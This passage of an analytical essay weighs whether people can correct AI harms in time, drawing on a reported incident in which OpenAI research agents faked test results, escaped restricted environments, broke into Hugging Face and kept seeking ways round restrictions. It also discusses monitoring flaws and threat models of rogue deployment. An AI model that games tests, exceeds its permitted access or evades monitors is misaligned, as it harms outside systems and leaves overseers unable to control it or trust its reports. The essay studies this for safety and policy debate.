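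OpenAI calculates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the calculation does not show how well the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI is also changing its training so that models are rewarded for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and learn to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address the causes more directly than another repair to the store would.

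The new defences did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training.

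OpenAI reported that it had found no way for agents to reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors. But the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found serious weaknesses in the monitoring during a pilot review earlier that year, including a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

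In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Garfinkel expected developers to be able to make quick decisions of this kind. OpenAI continued the series, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

These pauses show that a developer can still stop its systems and is sometimes willing to accept the delay. It is less clear that the corrections last. OpenAI observed in July that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, whereas a newer model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way round it. If models keep getting more persistent, defences that worked on one model may fail on the next.

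OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and people responded to it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agrees that it was a major one but warns in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might not leave as much evidence.

### Gaps in the evidence

We know a lot about the agents' motives because the agents wrote them down. But an agent that successfully altered its own record would leave no sign of it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely that this happened. The faked results they found were crude, and if other agents had already learned to erase the evidence, the researchers would expect to see some attempts of middling skill. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the skill develops gradually and that the investigators would notice the intermediate stages.

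The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the 1,300 records, because many ran to millions of words or fragments of words. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

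OpenAI also limited what the investigators could do. It chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before agents gained control of more of its systems. It could remove confidential information from their report, although they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. According to The Decoder, METR had called in late July, shortly before this investigation began, for broader investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

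The attack left evidence outside OpenAI. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the two companies found they had been tracking the same stolen passwords and outside account. Hugging Face would have known someone had broken in even if the agents had erased every record at OpenAI. By contrast, a model that quietly did badly on a safety test would leave no second set of records, because only its developer would have been watching.

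## How much the difference weakens the inference

Road accidents, resistant bacteria, cigarette companies and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could all serve as comparisons for future harm from AI, and they lead to very different forecasts. The probability we give an event depends on which past events we count as similar, which statisticians call the *reference-class problem*. One way to handle it is to use several classes and state how much weight each one gets.

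### A forecast from three kinds of harm

Let *P* be the chance that people correct a serious harm from AI in time, before it does damage they cannot repair:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the chances that the harm is passive, selection-driven or strategic, and they add up to 1. The rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that each kind is corrected in time.

Suppose the rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted past harms carefully enough to measure the real rates. An optimist who expects most AI harms to resemble faulty products might choose weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pessimist who expects a lot of resistance might choose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

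- Optimist: 0.63 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.78
- Pessimist: 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.51

The two agree about the success rates, yet their overall estimates differ by 27 percentage points. The simple argument from past adaptation also relies on weights, but they are unstated. If past harms were 80 per cent passive, 15 per cent selection-driven and 5 per cent strategic, the same rates would give an overall success rate of about 83 per cent. Anyone who applies that figure to AI assumes that AI harms will come in the same mix and that each kind will be as easy to correct as before.

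### Which input matters most

The two rates differ by 0.6, so moving 10 percentage points of weight from passive to strategic harm lowers *P* by 6 points, regardless of whose weights we start from. Changing a rate affects *P* more when that rate has more weight. The table varies one rate at a time, using a wider range for rates with weaker evidence.

| Rate | Range | Change in *P*, optimist's weights | Change in *P*, pessimist's weights |
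|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.8 to 0.95 | 10.5 points | 3 points |
| Selection-driven | 0.4 to 0.8 | 8 points | 12 points |
| Strategic | 0.05 to 0.6 | 5.5 points | 27.5 points |

The share of harm that is strategic therefore matters most to the disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist. The pessimist's forecast depends just as much on how often people can correct such harm, though this rate hardly affects the optimist's. The share matters more when the rate is low. If people could correct 60 per cent of strategic harms, the two forecasts would be 15 points apart, but at 5 per cent they would be 37 points apart.

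The optimist weights each kind of harm by how common it is, without regard to its size, so someone who thinks strategic harm will be rare can still be a pessimist. Suppose that each strategic harm would do 20 times as much damage as a harm of another kind, and that correcting a harm in time prevents all of its damage. Out of 100 harms, the 90 passive and selection-driven ones would do 90 units of damage if left uncorrected, and the 10 strategic ones would do 200. People would then correct 78 per cent of the harms but prevent only 135 of the 290 units of damage, or 47 per cent.

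The success rate also depends on the deadline. Suppose people eventually correct 90 per cent of passive harms, but half of those corrections take more than 30 years. If the corrections arrive at a steady rate, only about a fifth of them come within ten years, so the success rate with a ten-year deadline is 19 per cent. Asbestos and leaded petrol count as successes only with a long deadline. AI developers can sometimes change a model overnight, so past delays may overstate how long corrections to AI would take, but courts and legislatures have not sped up in the same way.

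### The missing record for AI opponents

Every completed case we could use to estimate the rate for strategic harm involves human opponents. The record is therefore useful for assessing harm from people who misuse AI or defend unsafe products, but it provides little evidence about harm that an AI system plans itself.

We can split the pessimist's weight of 0.5 into 0.2 for human opponents and 0.3 for AI systems acting on their own behalf. If the rate for human opponents is 0.3 and the rate for AI opponents is an unknown *x*, then *P* = 0.42 + 0.3*x*. The forecast could be anywhere from 42 to 72 per cent, and historical research would not narrow that range. For an optimist who gives AI opponents a weight of only 0.02, the range would be two percentage points.

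The July attack is a partial case, and OpenAI eventually stopped the agents. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their parameters out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company could therefore still switch them off, so the attack doesn't show how well people would do against a system running on computers they had not found.

Before the attack, METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they did not have the means to make one highly robust, but expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. If METR was right, *x* was fairly high in early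 2026 and will fall unless defences improve too, so even a good estimate would soon go out of date. METR's evidence was limited because any company could have withdrawn silently from the exercise or asked for redactions.

### Biases in the record of past cases

Even for human opponents, the cases people remember are a poor sample. The response to the Morris worm is one remembered success. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself out of control, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. System administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence overnight. The American government then backed a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

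The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that CERT, the response team created after the Morris worm, took five weeks to be officially announced and began with four part-time workers, and that the wider network of response teams took about fifteen years to build. Later testimony said CERT had appeared within 72 hours. The response was slow to succeed even though the opponent was an easy one, since Morris had not intended the damage and briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first.

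The record also leaves out deceptions that were never exposed, as the tobacco, lead and oil cases suggested. If historians know of 20 strategic harms and people corrected 6 of them in time, the success rate looks like 30 per cent. If another 20 remain hidden, the true rate is at most 15 per cent. This bias is worst for strategic harm, because somebody is trying to stay out of the record. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because an engineer who fixes a dangerous design before anyone is hurt may leave nothing for historians to find.

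Several cases can also share one cause. American road safety, the ban on leaded petrol and the early restrictions on CFCs all depended on the same country's courts, universities, press and federal agencies. Statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Twelve cases with a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent cases. A dozen successes would then mostly show that one set of institutions worked well for a few decades. If AI weakened those institutions, all twelve cases would become poor guides at once.

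Anyone who can look back on the past belongs to a society that survived, whether its chance of surviving was high or low. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) lists the absence of any catastrophe so far among the common reasons for dismissing the danger from AI. That absence is weak evidence about catastrophes that would leave no survivors, though it is some evidence about smaller disasters. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to count them.

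Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further, saying that confidence in adapting as before is constantly misplaced. They argue mainly that nobody knows how fast AI will develop or how it will fail, so people should prepare for the worst. That is a good reason to prepare, but uncertainty alone does not make the true success rate low. They also cite a 2019 conversation in which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the chance that things will go well by default at 90 per cent, because he expected people to learn from smaller failures first. On the illustrative rates above, *P* could reach 0.9 only if every AI harm were passive. An optimist as confident as Shah must therefore also expect a much higher success rate against adversarial harms than the one assumed above.

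### The argument from absent behaviour

The participant who defended the ordinary-technology view in the discussion of the Wright brothers gave a different reason for lowering w₃. The participant argued that if AI tended to seek power without limit, people should have seen some evidence by now, and that the absence of evidence counts against the hypothesis. The reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how likely the evidence was to have appeared already.

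Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the hypothesis that advanced AI will tend to resist correction. They think clear signs had a 50 per cent chance of appearing by now if the hypothesis is true, and that something similar had only a 5 per cent chance of appearing if it is false. If no signs have appeared, their confidence should fall to about 34 per cent. But if existing systems were too weak to resist, so that signs had only a 10 per cent chance of appearing even if the hypothesis is true, it should fall only to about 49 per cent.

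The broad form of the argument no longer holds after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents worked around a repair and prepared to deceive a scorer. The narrow form, about unlimited power-seeking, still holds because the agents were mostly pursuing a test score. How much the incident should change someone's view depends on how likely each side would have considered such behaviour beforehand. If it had a 90 per cent chance of appearing when AI tends to resist correction, and a 60 per cent chance when AI merely exploits badly designed tasks, someone who gave the first explanation a 50 per cent chance should now give it 60 per cent.

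Some experts would say the difference weakens the inference even less. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the models had autonomy or intent. She blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that she thinks would have prevented the incident. She may well be right about prevention, but a harm can be adversarial without intent, as with resistant bacteria, so denying intent does not make the harm passive. Her criticism is better understood as a claim about how often people can succeed in correcting such behaviour. They could correct it with ordinary precautions, but in this case the developer did not take them.

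Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the ordinary-technology view, do not rely on an absence of misbehaviour. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they set out points of agreement with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Both groups expected AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, expected that tests would often miss this, and recommended treating every system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. Much of their disagreement is about whether such AI will arrive that soon.

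### Gradual impact and the choice of comparison

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* object to the inference that AI is an ordinary technology because its impact is slow. The pseudonymous writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a change can be slow and still be different in kind from anything before it. Slow adoption is evidence about the hospitals and companies adopting AI, but much weaker evidence about AI itself. She adds that if people always expected continuity, they could never predict a change larger than the largest so far.

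This is a fair objection to using electricity as the only comparison, but it does not supply a better one. She puts AI in a new category because it imitates thought, whereas earlier technologies assisted it. A new category has no past cases, so we cannot calculate a success rate from it. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes another category, and there is no neutral way to choose among them. The weighted sum at least lets people use more than one.

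The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* questions whether adoption is slow, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though few hospitals had installed complex prediction tools. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither covers the organisations that matter most here, AI developers, which can use their newest models the day they are ready.

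In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy it, not when developers build it, which leaves people many chances to intervene. The Hugging Face attack is awkward for this thesis because most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a network is already a kind of deployment. That reply would preserve the principle, but the long delay before public use would no longer offer much protection.

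### Resilience regardless of the source

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its risks are abnormal, because even developers cannot predict them. In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They argue for resilience against misuse.

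Their main example is computer security. Companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, while governments did not restrict computers in response. The companies' defences worked wherever an attack came from. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were freely available, but defenders often gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Similarly, a laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous genetic material obstructs an attacker whether or not AI helped to plan the attack.

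The weights in the weighted sum add up to 1, so a defence that raised all three success rates by 0.1 would raise *P* by 0.1 for both optimists and pessimists. They could therefore agree to pay for it without first settling how adversarial AI will be.

But a defence can work the same way whoever is attacking and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, as card fraud shows. If resilience added 0.1 to the first two rates and only 0.02 to the third, the optimist would gain about 9 points and the pessimist about 6. Kapoor and Narayanan also make this argument about people who misuse AI. For misaligned systems, they rely more on external controls, which a system could not overcome by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project answers that a sufficiently capable system might persuade officials to loosen those controls. External controls are safest when the system cannot influence the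 people who maintain them.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was rough. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also think that American governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Their essay therefore makes a strong case that societies could adapt, but gives less reason to think they will.

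### Opponents that people can see

People might even correct a harm faster when an adversary causes it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in a newspaper essay, reposted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), that people react most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden. Global warming has none of these features. He noted that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed at least a quarter of a million people a year. He thought the government would make climate change its top priority if a dictator were causing it. By this reasoning, a rogue AI system should alarm people more than a slow chemical leak.

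Gilbert's account of attention is plausible, but he didn't test which harms people correct. One letter in the Los Angeles Times' *We are the villain* (2006) replied that Europeans were already using less fuel without needing an enemy. The historical cases are also mixed. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer within about two years of learning of the hole, while well-known cigarette companies held off regulation for decades.

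The response to the Hugging Face attack fits Gilbert's account better. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a journalist recalls hearing a warning about superintelligence in May 2026 but not writing about it because unemployment and other issues seemed more pressing. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, but also as evidence of how widely the incident had roused the industry.

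A hidden opponent would produce no such response. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in, but much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, as Platformer stresses. Suppose people correct 60 per cent of strategic harms when the opponent is visible and 10 per cent when it is hidden. If 40 per cent of opponents are visible, the overall rate is the 0.3 used above. If only 10 per cent are, it falls to 0.15, and the pessimist's *P* falls from 51 to about 44 per cent. A strategic agent has some control over whether it is visible, so Gilbert's effect helps mainly against careless opponents.

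### Gradual harm with no opponent

Some harms from AI need no adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the effects of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter their users, effects that surprised most observers. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also happen without any system planning it. The objection that AI will resist correction does not apply to such harms, so the record of passive and selection-driven harms is the right place to look for guidance.

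That record is not always encouraging, and Gilbert's essay suggests one reason. He wrote that nobody would notice if a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks. People may accept a change over twenty years that they would reject if it happened overnight. The success rate for slow, passive harms could therefore be well below 0.9, for reasons unrelated to resistance. Regular measurement is the obvious remedy, as it was for road deaths. An organisation could check each year which decisions its staff can still make without AI, and compare the results with those from the first year rather than the previous year.
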